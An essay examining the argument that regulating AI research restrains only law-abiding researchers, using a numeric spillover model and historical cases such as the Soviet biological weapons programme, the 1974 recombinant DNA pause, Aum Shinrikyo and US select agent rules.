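# Whether regulating AI research restrains only the researchers who obey the law

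## The argument that AI rules bind only those who obey them

The asymmetry argument is an objection to restricting research on artificial intelligence (AI). It holds that restrictions do harm because they slow the companies, universities and individuals who work openly and would obey, while secret state programmes and criminals carry on as before. Politicians, company heads and scholars have used versions of it against treaties, domestic regulation and proposals for a pause. Older versions concern biotechnology and nanotechnology.

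Most of the AI research now in dispute concerns large neural networks. A developer trains such a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training requires compute, the computing power of many chips working together, which regulators often measure in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The finished model is a file, which some developers keep private and others publish as an open-weight model that anyone can run and alter. The technology is also dual-use, meaning that armies and fraudsters can use the same chips and methods that serve medicine or advertising. These features make the asymmetry argument appealing, since a file is easier to move across a border than a reactor. They also create the argument's main difficulty, because secret programmes and criminals rely partly on openly published research.

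### Relinquishment and the underground

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He wrote that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that a law forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

The argument took its familiar form seven years later, in a dispute over an essay in the magazine *Wired*. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, warned of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Their products might copy themselves, and making them would require only knowledge, not the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons had required. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by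 limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy thought it would be difficult but not impossible to verify that others were keeping the rules. He expected verification to require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, with checks on computer networks as well as buildings, an ethical code for scientists and people willing to blow the whistle. He observed that verification becomes harder the more closely forbidden work resembles permitted work, and that commercial technologies offer few clear lines between the two. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally. As he understood it, the reasoning behind that decision was the opposite of the asymmetry argument. Creating the weapons would take enormous effort but copying them would be easy, so an American programme would sooner or later have equipped rogue states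 and terrorists.

In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy of relinquishment. He argued that if law-abiding people abandoned a broad field such as nanotechnology, the work would go underground, out of reach of ethics and regulation, and only "less stable, less responsible practitioners" such as terrorists would have the expertise. He repeated the point in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a magazine exchange with the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, who also opposed relinquishment, but because he thought nobody can judge in advance where a technology is heading.

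Later users of Kurzweil's argument tend to leave out how much regulation he accepted. He disagreed with Joy about how broad relinquishment should be. He endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline that nanotechnologists not build devices able to copy themselves in a natural environment. He also wanted oversight by regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. The monopoly he feared would arise only if cooperative researchers stopped altogether, not if a rule merely slowed them. He named no technology that had gone underground after a ban, and his one test case, the computer virus, concerns how well defenders cope with a threat that nobody had tried to relinquish.

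The philosopher Max More objected in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* that less careful or less benevolent developers would refuse even Kurzweil's narrow restrictions. The futurist Jamais Cascio argued in *Open the Future* that the state also gains, because attempts at control drive powerful technologies into the hands of secretive government agencies, political movements and global corporations.

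### Rival states

*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010) made the argument mainly about governments. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that computing is so central to military power that nobody could regulate AI research without empowering "the worst nations on earth". If the United States gave up AI alone, he argued, rogue states would have a greater incentive to develop it. A global agreement would face the obstacles that had defeated nuclear disarmament, for which he cited Iran and North Korea, and it would be harder to verify. A bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas many routes lead to advanced AI and the research "can be done in a garage". He thought Joy's oath for scientists would also fail, because many would refuse it, governments would stop others from honouring it, and even willing scientists could not tell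 which discoveries would advance AI.

The garage no longer describes where leading AI research happens. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites an internal OpenAI estimate that one very large data centre could cost $100 billion. But the same article gives figures that partly support McGinnis. Matching GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 by 2022. A small group therefore cannot lead the field, but it can repeat the leaders' work a few years later at a fraction of the price, largely because the leaders and others have since published better methods. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) is a survey of proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of task. Sotala and Yampolskiy granted that AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme, but added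 that cutting-edge research tends to need investments large enough for others to notice.

McGinnis also said that a state would struggle to enforce a research ban against its own residents, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. The harm he fears arises only if the rule works at home and fails elsewhere. If people can evade it at home as easily as abroad, it does little to hold the home country back. He could answer that universities and companies would obey even without close policing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty against AI that far surpasses human ability, relies on this kind of compliance. It predicts that limits on funding and publication will have a large effect because most researchers want to be law-abiding and employed. That may well be true in an authoritarian state too, as long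 as its government intends to keep the agreement.

By the 2020s the argument was common in Washington. Abiri reports that American officials rejected a global pause, arguing that authoritarian competitors would ignore it, and that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would give power to adversaries.

The physicist Steven Koonin, a former US under secretary for science, gives the fullest recent statement of this argument in *Regulating AI Development* (2026). He thinks rules on the use of AI are workable, but he sees three obstacles to rules on the development of more capable systems.

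The first obstacle is verification. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and fissile material, which inspectors can look for. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or a campaign to vaccinate a state's own population. Koonin argues that AI development leaves no distinctive trace, because the chips are on sale, the methods are published, and a data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather. His second obstacle is self-interest. He thinks the record of climate and arms treaties shows that states keep agreements when compliance requires little sacrifice and defect when it requires more, and AI could bring both wealth and military power. The last obstacle is that AI benefits so many groups. Most countries could give up nuclear weapons without losing much that voters would miss, but restraining AI would set doctors,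 farmers and software developers against the treaty.

He infers from this that open societies with the rule of law would comply genuinely and visibly, while for closed states compliance would be "optional". A treaty would therefore restrain the competitors of the states that cause most concern, but not those states themselves.

Koonin's three obstacles do not all support the same conclusion. If doctors, farmers and companies would force any democratic government to abandon its restraint, democracies would not be the ones left bound. His account of open publication raises a further problem, because a secret programme that builds on published methods loses something when publication slows. His objection allows for this, since he opposes regulation that slows Western development "without equivalently slowing others", which is a complaint about how much each side is slowed. He also grants that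 nuclear non-proliferation slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

He supports some rules even though they bind only those who obey them. He would require AI companies in the United States to document their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body. He favours narrow agreements against AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal weapons without meaningful human control. The rest of his programme is stronger defences, public money for research into how models work inside, and a policy of keeping the United States at the front of the field.

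### Three claims and four kinds of actor

The asymmetry argument bundles three claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The burden claim is that a rule burdens cooperative researchers more than anyone else. This is nearly always true and easy to document. The burdens include paperwork, delay, forbidden experiments and the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful work because they fear breaking an unclear or burdensome rule. AI rules are prone to this effect. Sotala and Yampolskiy report other researchers' view that no clear line divides general AI from narrower systems, and a scientist who is unsure whether a rule on general AI covers a project may avoid the project.

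The no-effect claim is that a rule does not slow covert and criminal actors at all, so a single working channel of influence refutes it. One such channel is spillover, the help that one group's research gives another through publications, trained people, released software or theft. Another is a chokepoint, an input that is scarce, made by few suppliers and hard to replace, so that controlling it affects even people who ignore the law. Koonin describes one in DNA synthesis, where a firm that screens its orders can refuse to make a dangerous sequence whether or not the customer obeys the regulations.

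The net-harm claim is that the world is worse off with the rule than without it. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a rule that leaves every secret programme untouched may still be worth having if it prevents a disastrous accident in a law-abiding laboratory. The net-harm claim can also be true when the no-effect claim is false, if a rule slows a hostile state a little and its rivals a great deal. Anyone who makes the net-harm claim needs a view about which danger is greatest, and much disagreement over AI rules is fundamentally about that. Koonin and McGinnis worry most about who leads, while Joy worried about what anyone might build.

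"Those who do not obey" is too broad a category for testing this argument. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a study of how inspectors might police a research ban, distinguishes three possible violators: states with secret projects, established and generally law-abiding organisations, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. Its examples of established organisations include both OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so its categories do not match Koonin's division between open and closed societies. A company in an authoritarian state may obey rules that its government enforces, even when the government itself runs a secret project.

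There are four kinds of actor, counting the researchers whom a rule exempts. Cooperative researchers obey the rule. An exempt programme is state research that the rule openly leaves out, usually on grounds of defence or national security. A covert programme is research that a state conducts secretly in breach of a rule or treaty it has accepted. Criminals, including rogue academics, break the law on their own initiative, for money, ideology or curiosity.

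Exempt and covert programmes are easy to confuse because both may be secret, but they need different remedies. Inspectors can expose a covert programme, but an exempt one breaks no rule, so the only remedy is for the legislators or negotiators who wrote the exemption to remove it. An exemption can also help a covert programme hide, because outsiders who may not enter a defence laboratory cannot tell permitted work from forbidden work. When a rule restrains universities but lets a military laboratory pursue the same research, the restraint is unequal even though the laboratory breaks no law.

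Unlike states, most criminals want tools that work and have little interest in discovery, so the release of software and open-weight models matters more to them than the pace of research. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that find and exploit weaknesses in computers, states that regulation "cannot constrain black-hat actors" (criminal hackers). It also calls for clear rules that protect ethical research while slowing adoption by malicious actors. These statements are consistent only if the first means that criminals will not obey the rules. Whether the rules slow them down depends on what they can get from people who do obey.

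### A worked example of spillover

An example with invented figures shows how the claims differ. Cooperative researchers produce 100 units of progress a year and a covert programme produces 20, so the cooperative researchers lead by 5 to 1. Of the programme's 20 units, 14 depend on open research and 6 on its own work.

If a rule halves cooperative output to 50 units and nobody enforces it against the covert programme, the covert programme still produces 6 units of its own but receives 7 from open research instead of 14. Its total output falls by 35%, from 20 units to 13, so the claim that the rule has no effect on it is false. But the cooperative researchers' lead also shrinks, from 5:1 to about 3.8:1, which is what defenders of the asymmetry argument fear.

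Let *r* be the fraction by which the rule cuts cooperative output, *e* the fraction by which it cuts the covert programme's own work, and *σ* the share of covert output that rests on open research. The covert programme then slows by *rσ* + *e*(1 − *σ*). In the example, *e* is zero, so the slowdown is 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. The ratio between the two sides stays the same only when the rule cuts the covert programme's own work by the same fraction as cooperative output (*e* = *r*). If both sides' output falls by half, the result is 50 against 10.

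| Situation | Cooperative output | Covert output from open research | Covert programme's own work | Covert total | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 14 | 6 | 20 | 5 to 1 |
| Rule halves cooperative output | 50 | 7 | 6 | 13 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Same rule; enforcement halves the covert programme's own work | 50 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 to 1 |
| Same rule; a chokepoint cuts that work by three quarters | 50 | 7 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 5.9 to 1 |
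| Same rule; people and money move underground | 50 | 7 | 13 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Same rule; the covert programme never used open research | 50 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 |

The row in which work moves underground quantifies Kurzweil's warning. For the covert programme to lose nothing, its own work must more than double, from 6 to 13. That could happen if a ban put many specialists out of work and a secret programme could hire them. Historians can check this prediction against past bans.

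A lead can also be measured in time. Suppose some dangerous capability takes 200 units to reach. Without the rule, the cooperative side gets there in 2 years and the covert programme in 10, a head start of 8 years. With the rule, they take 4 years and about 15.4, so the head start grows to more than 11 years even though the ratio falls. If the covert programme never used open research, the head start drops to 6 years instead. The size of the spillover can therefore determine whether a rule gives the cooperative side more time or less.

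Rules need not cut output, either. If cooperative researchers kept producing 100 units but halved what reaches the covert programme, through better security or less publication, the covert programme would again fall to 13 and the lead would rise to 7.7 to 1. But cooperative researchers also learn from one another's papers, so secrecy would probably reduce their output below 100.

The example favours regulation in one respect, because spillover falls as soon as open research slows. A real programme can draw for years on what is already in print, and no rule can recall a published paper or an open-weight model. The 35% is therefore better read as what happens once existing papers and models have lost their value, which takes longer in a slow field than in a fast one.

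To test the asymmetry argument, a historical case has to show how much the rule hindered cooperative researchers and how much the covert or criminal work depended on theirs. It also has to show whether anything, such as inspection or a chokepoint, directly affected the covert programme's work, and whether people and money moved from open to secret research. It must distinguish states that were exempt from the start from states that cheated. A covert programme's survival does not answer any of these questions, because the programme might have been larger or faster without the rule.

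### Replies and an alternative

The most general reply is that every law binds the law-abiding first. A licence for explosives takes a quarry time and money to obtain and does not restrain a thief who already has a stock. Legislators keep the licence because they judge it by its total effect, which includes making the next theft harder and helping the police to recognise one. Koonin himself reasons this way about DNA synthesis, where he supports screening even though it burdens honest laboratories. The reply shows that a rule's burden on the law-abiding is not enough reason to reject it, but it does not establish that the total effect of any particular AI rule justifies that burden.

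Another reply is that states end up worse off if they all accept the asymmetry argument. Suppose two states can each choose restraint or a race. Mutual restraint is worth 3 to each and a mutual race 1 to each, while a state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1. Each has good reason to refuse a rule that the other might break, but both would be better off if they kept to it. Verification can change the outcome. If detection and penalties reduced the lone racer's gain from 4 to 2, a state would do better to show restraint if its rival did, though it would still race if it expected its rival to race. Defenders of the asymmetry argument can accept all this and reply that an unverified treaty leaves the state that obeys it with 0, so the analysis does not settle the disagreement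 between Joy and McGinnis.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further and denies that racing benefits even the state that wins. The article calls the belief that a country should drop safety oversight to stay ahead "Regulation Sacrifice", and the result when every country does so "mutually assured deregulation". The belief depends on three premises: that a lead gained by deregulation lasts, that oversight slows developers enough to matter, and that arriving first adds more security than hasty deployment removes.

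Abiri argues that spillover is too fast for a lead to last. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from users' preferences; by February 2025 the gap was 1.7%. Developers openly released about two thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023. One of Meta's language models leaked that year, an intruder stole internal details from OpenAI, and researchers often changed employers and countries. These figures are now dated, and a ranking of public chatbots is weak evidence about military systems or unreleased models, but they do show that spillover was large in those years. Abiri does not pursue what this means for the asymmetry argument, which is that slowing the leader also slows its rivals if they catch up this fast by using its work.

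The evidence that oversight places little burden on developers is weaker. IBM reported that common standards for tracing data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, and British financial firms reached the market 40% faster under a supervised testing scheme. Neither result concerns a limit on research. Abiri also reports that Chinese regulators held back the company Baidu's chatbot for roughly six months and that American banking reform burdened small banks most. A well-designed duty to test and disclose may burden developers little, but a ban or a ceiling on compute is meant to slow them, so better design cannot remove that burden.

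Unlike McGinnis, Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation in general, because states had brought many earlier technologies under international rules and because an arms race seemed to them among the worst possible outcomes. They did so while accepting that limits in one country might spur others to go faster, that a single state outside an agreement could defeat it, and that developers who despise a rule will comply only with its letter. They did not claim to know which form of regulation would work.

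Instead of forbidding dangerous AI, McGinnis wanted the American government to fund "friendly" AI, meaning AI that will not decide on its own to harm people. He thought officials could not specify such a system in advance, so neither detailed requirements nor a prize would work. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists choose among proposals, as the National Institutes of Health does in medicine, with a small budget that would grow if the work succeeded. A friendly system with a head start might then help contain less friendly ones.

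The claim that rules burden only those who obey them does not apply to grants, which impose no burden on anyone. Grants can also be combined with rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy treat public funding and review boards as two ways to help knowledge about safety advance faster than capability. However, McGinnis wanted projects that would both advance AI and make it safe, and covert programmes can also use whatever such projects publish, so a government in a hurry can copy the advances without the safeguards.

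## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical case for the asymmetry argument. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or transfer germs and toxins as weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, signed it, and secretly broke it for about two decades. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a notice of the standard history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, no other nation has run a programme as large or as advanced.

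### A treaty without inspections

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, before any treaty required it, and extended the decision to toxins in February 1970. Over the next three years, the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defences, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed an international ban. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, changed its position in 1971, and settled the final wording with the United States. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's (2014) testimony to the US House of Representatives, points out that the two governments removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Laboratories could therefore go on studying dangerous germs without having to admit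 outside inspectors.

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the ban, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. The older programme dated from 1928 and had bred its microbes by conventional selection, whereas the new one would use genetic engineering. The ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health each ran part of it, as did Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes that organisation as a civilian drug and vaccine company, founded in 1973, that served as cover for weapons work.

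Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in the whole programme, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. The Federation of American Scientists attributes about forty sites, a dozen of them major, to Biopreparat alone, so the totals depend on what one includes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, though about half of Biopreparat's staff worked on cures and antidotes. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start mass-producing weapons if the leadership expected a major war.

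### How the secret held

Biopreparat's cover worked partly because some of it was true. About 15% of the work at its institutes was civilian, which gave the staff something to show visitors and neighbours. Employees who could see that the work was military were told that the institute was developing defences against biological attack, which the treaty allows. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

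Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that officials classified this programme more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal and nuclear weapons were not. He thinks that only a few people even on the General Staff knew of it while officials were discussing its expansion. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the treaty, but those at Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles that set out the ban. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the programme, doubted that any adult could work there without guessing its purpose.

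The KGB, the Soviet security service, used the asymmetry argument to justify the weapons programme to its scientists, although the programme was itself breaking the treaty. All of the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. The officers offered no evidence, and some of the scientists found the briefings crude.

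After November 1969 the FBI and the US Army encouraged this belief by using a double agent to tell Moscow that a secret American programme had survived Nixon's decision. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the deception until 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls it incomprehensibly foolish, but he found no trace of it in the Central Committee papers he obtained. From interviews with former officials, he concluded that it had not affected the Soviet decision to break the treaty. Soviet suspicion did not depend on the deception. When the Soviet health minister toured the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, as they were starting to be converted to cancer research, he complained that the visit was superficial.

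### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and kept foreign investigators out. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) uses declassified files and later testimony to trace the outbreak to a military plant where maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter.

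That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first rumours. American analysts then reviewed their satellite images and signal intercepts from the spring, and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. By 1980 they believed that a weapons plant had released the anthrax, but they could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, doubted their sources, and as late as 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet account. He changed his mind after Russia let him investigate in 1992 and 1993. The autopsy slides showed that the victims had inhaled the anthrax, and most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the compound.

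Even then Meselson thought that the amount released might have been small enough to come from defensive research. American weapons experts ridiculed his estimate, and defectors' testimony supports the experts. But the dispute shows how a state can use a permitted activity to hide a forbidden one. The suspicion did not stop the programme, and the military moved its anthrax production to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

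Western governments had no inside account of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to follow the reaction in Moscow. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said, and the foreign ministry backed down the next day.

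The American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest on 14 May 1990. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, an account of the programme that Hoffman considers highly selective. Officials were misleading Gorbachev, although Leitenberg says the Politburo papers leave no doubt that he knew the programme existed. Over the next fourteen months, British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times and received denials.

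Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation privately to President Bush in February 1992 and banned the programme by decree that April. In June the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that he had publicly acknowledged military research as the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. A few months later a second important defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Ken Alibek, reached the United States. In his memoir *Biohazard*, Alibek recalls that nearly every important government institution had taken part in the programme.

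Yeltsin's decree may not have ended the work. The Spectator (1993) obtained a letter of August 1992 in which the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state told their Russian counterpart they were still concerned. In September Russia agreed to open its military laboratories to British and American visitors, but its negotiators obstructed the arrangement until it collapsed in 1996. In 2014 three of those laboratories were still closed to foreign visitors, and Leitenberg said there was no way of knowing whether they did offensive work. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) lists Russia and North Korea as states with active offensive programmes.

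### Whether the ban enlarged the programme

Alibek finds it ironic that the great expansion began with Moscow's endorsement of the treaty. Zilinskas places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971, before the 1972 ban, and his explanation of it hardly involves the treaty. This order of events makes it unlikely that the treaty encouraged the expansion by promising the Soviet Union a monopoly, as a defender of the asymmetry argument could claim.

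In his account the programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and some commanders wanted to close it because nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Two men rescued it: Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run it for years, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted biochemist who advised the Politburo. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and suppressed his opponents. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. His colleagues claimed, perhaps wrongly, that he said the party would give nothing for ten new drugs but full support for one new weapon. Zilinskas adds that Brezhnev may have welcomed a large military programme as an answer to critics of his improving relations with Washington.

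These motives would have existed without a treaty. The American withdrawal may well have added another, the chance of an advantage over a rival that had disarmed, but Nixon had made that decision unilaterally in 1969, before the ban. If he had kept the American programme, Smirnov and Ovchinnikov could have pointed to a real threat instead of an imaginary one. The ban failed to stop the Soviet programme, but it probably did little to enlarge it.

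The treaty did make the programme more secret, which may have slowed it. The political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has compared several state and terrorist programmes, argues that secrecy slows biological weapons work because scientists pass on practical skills by working together, and secret programmes separate them. The Soviet results fit her argument, though they do not prove it. In 1990, after almost twenty years of genetic engineering, the stockpile still consisted of conventional strains, and the military could not deliver them to any part of the United States except Alaska.

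The prospect of inspections moved Soviet leaders to act after their signature on the 1972 treaty had failed to. In November 1986 the Politburo began to discuss destroying the stockpile, because diplomats were negotiating a separate treaty on chemical weapons that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The leaders still meant to keep the rest of the programme, and the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989. The claim that the ban did not slow the covert programme is close to correct for the years before 1986, in large part because there were no inspections.

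### What the West gave up and what Moscow borrowed

The case is much weaker evidence for the burden claim. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty, partly on the grounds that they lacked military usefulness. Defensive research remained legal, and the treaty did not affect university biologists or drug companies in their work. It prevented almost no research that Western researchers or their governments still wanted.

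Zilinskas judges that the NATO countries could hardly have defended themselves against a Soviet biological attack. But American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from Soviet ones, and the treaty did not limit government spending on vaccines and detection. The United States also still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

Whether the world was better off with the treaty depends largely on what other countries would have done without it. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, calls it an underlying success that biological weapons have not become widespread, and gives the treaty much of the credit (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). His view can't be tested, and most states may never have wanted such weapons. But judging the treaty only by the Soviet Union leaves out nearly all of its 189 members.

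Soviet weapons scientists depended heavily on Western work. Theodor Rosebury, a bacteriologist who had worked in the American wartime programme, published an article and a book on biological warfare in the late 1940s. Some Soviet veterans told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The US Department of Defense later carelessly published technical details of its munitions, which Soviet designers apparently copied. Leitenberg found that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one already visible in the American programme before 1969.

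The new genetics also came from abroad. Aleksandr Baev, one of the biologists who brought it to the Soviet Union, recalled that a 1969 paper in *Nature* and news that the US Congress was putting $10 million into genetics had drawn his attention to the field. Ovchinnikov probably learned of the discoveries from his many Western contacts.

Spillover was therefore large, but the ban did almost nothing to reduce it. In the formula from the worked example, *σ* was high but *r* was close to zero. A rule cannot keep published science from a covert programme unless it restricts publication. That would have meant restricting molecular biology itself, and no government proposed to accept the harm to medicine. The treaty is a poor guide to what happens when a rule does restrain open research.

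### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists briefly tried that kind of restraint in 1974. Researchers had just learned to make recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In July the biochemist Paul Berg and ten American colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the risks. No law backed the request. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, including some from the Soviet Union, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that grew stricter as the risk increased.

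Soviet scientists continued recombinant DNA experiments during the pause. Biopreparat was a year old, and in 1974 the government ordered biotechnology to be developed faster for civilian use as well. Consistent with the asymmetry argument, cooperative researchers stopped while a covert programme continued.

The Soviet programme can have gained very little from the seven-month pause. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology, let alone how to apply genetic engineering. The first Soviet laboratory for the molecular biology and genetics of microorganisms had opened only in 1972. The Soviet Union was too far behind, and too reliant on foreign papers, to overtake the leaders in seven months, and the pause also gave it fewer new results to copy. The precautions did not seriously hamper Western research either. In 1978 scientists in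 California, some of them at the young company Genentech, used bacteria to make human insulin.

Because the pause was short and covered only some experiments, it is weak evidence about the effects of a ten-year ban. It is evidence, however, against the idea that any unilateral delay lets a rival take the lead. Whether that happens depends partly on the size of the existing lead and on how well the rival can work without the leader's publications.

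### Attempts to add inspections

From 1995 to 2001 diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001 and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that inspections would not catch cheats but would expose the secrets of honest companies and of American biological defence work, which was the asymmetry argument applied to verification instead of the ban.

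The objection has some force, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon. Soviet hosts lied to the first British and American visitors in January 1991, but Hoffman reports that the visitors left more suspicious, so even a staged tour gave them useful evidence. An inspection can be worthwhile without proving guilt if it makes deception harder and riskier.

Governments put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus, and CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two countries that have objected in recent sessions. In September 2025 President Trump promised the United Nations an American-led effort to enforce the treaty, including an AI verification system. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account of what followed, reports that American officials held one lunchtime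 event in Geneva that December, spoke at length about AI but hardly mentioned verification, and published no plan. Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting the same week.

By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5% of the group's report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The rest is difficult, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) highlights the dispute over when a state may refuse to export biological materials and technology. The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference has warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would not bring inspectors. A draft that The Trench describes would set up another group to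 work out verification measures, which might or might not be legally binding, and in August the United States raised questions about that wording.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known example of criminals who tried to make biological weapons. It had money, land and members with scientific training. Japanese law had banned such weapons since 1982, but the police were reluctant to investigate a registered religion, so in practice the law did not restrain the sect. It made several biological attacks in the early 1990s, and investigators know of no one who died in them. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo underground and killed thirteen people.

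Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, and several colleagues interviewed former members of the sect to find out why its biological work had failed. They concluded that the sect's scientists lacked practical skills that nobody can learn from published papers. The group's structure made this worse, because its leader chose people for their loyalty and those people did not test their results honestly. The anthrax that the sect sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine.

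The difficulty of the work, rather than the law, held the sect back. That is a reason to doubt that criminals will succeed wherever honest researchers stop. It applies only partly to AI, since running an open-weight model takes far less skill than laboratory work.

Danzig and his colleagues also found that police pressure disrupted the sect's weapons work but did not deter its leaders. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near the sect's compound, members hurriedly destroyed most of their chemical stocks and equipment. The sarin they released in March was rushed and impure, and a better batch would probably have killed many more people.

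## American pathogen rules and the researchers who obeyed them

The Biological Weapons Convention placed little burden on Western biologists because it left their research alone. American security rules on dangerous germs do restrict research, and scholars have measured part of the burden. Congress tightened these rules after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the autumn of 2001. It wanted to keep germs from thieves and terrorists, so any slowing of research was a side effect.

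### The select agent rules

Select agents are microbes and toxins that the US government lists as potentially severe threats to people, animals or plants. Congress ordered the first list in 1996, after a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations illegally obtained plague bacteria from an American culture collection. The early regulations dealt mainly with transfers between laboratories, according to *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018), a study for a US Air Force Academy project. A laboratory that already had a listed microbe and never shipped it had to do little to comply.

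Two later laws also regulated possession. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to hold a biological agent without a reasonable justification such as genuine research. It also barred some people from holding listed agents. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* explained at the time that these included anyone who had ever been committed to a mental institution, users of illegal drugs and people from countries known to support terrorism. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required facilities and individuals to register and introduced background checks. Under the U.S. Code, the checks also cover whether a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects a person of terrorism, involvement with a violent organisation or acting for a foreign power.

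The National Academies' *Research with Select Agents and Toxins* (2016) describes daily work under these laws. Scientists must work in designated rooms, keep an inventory that matches the vials in their freezers, report any loss or theft, and admit inspectors from several agencies.

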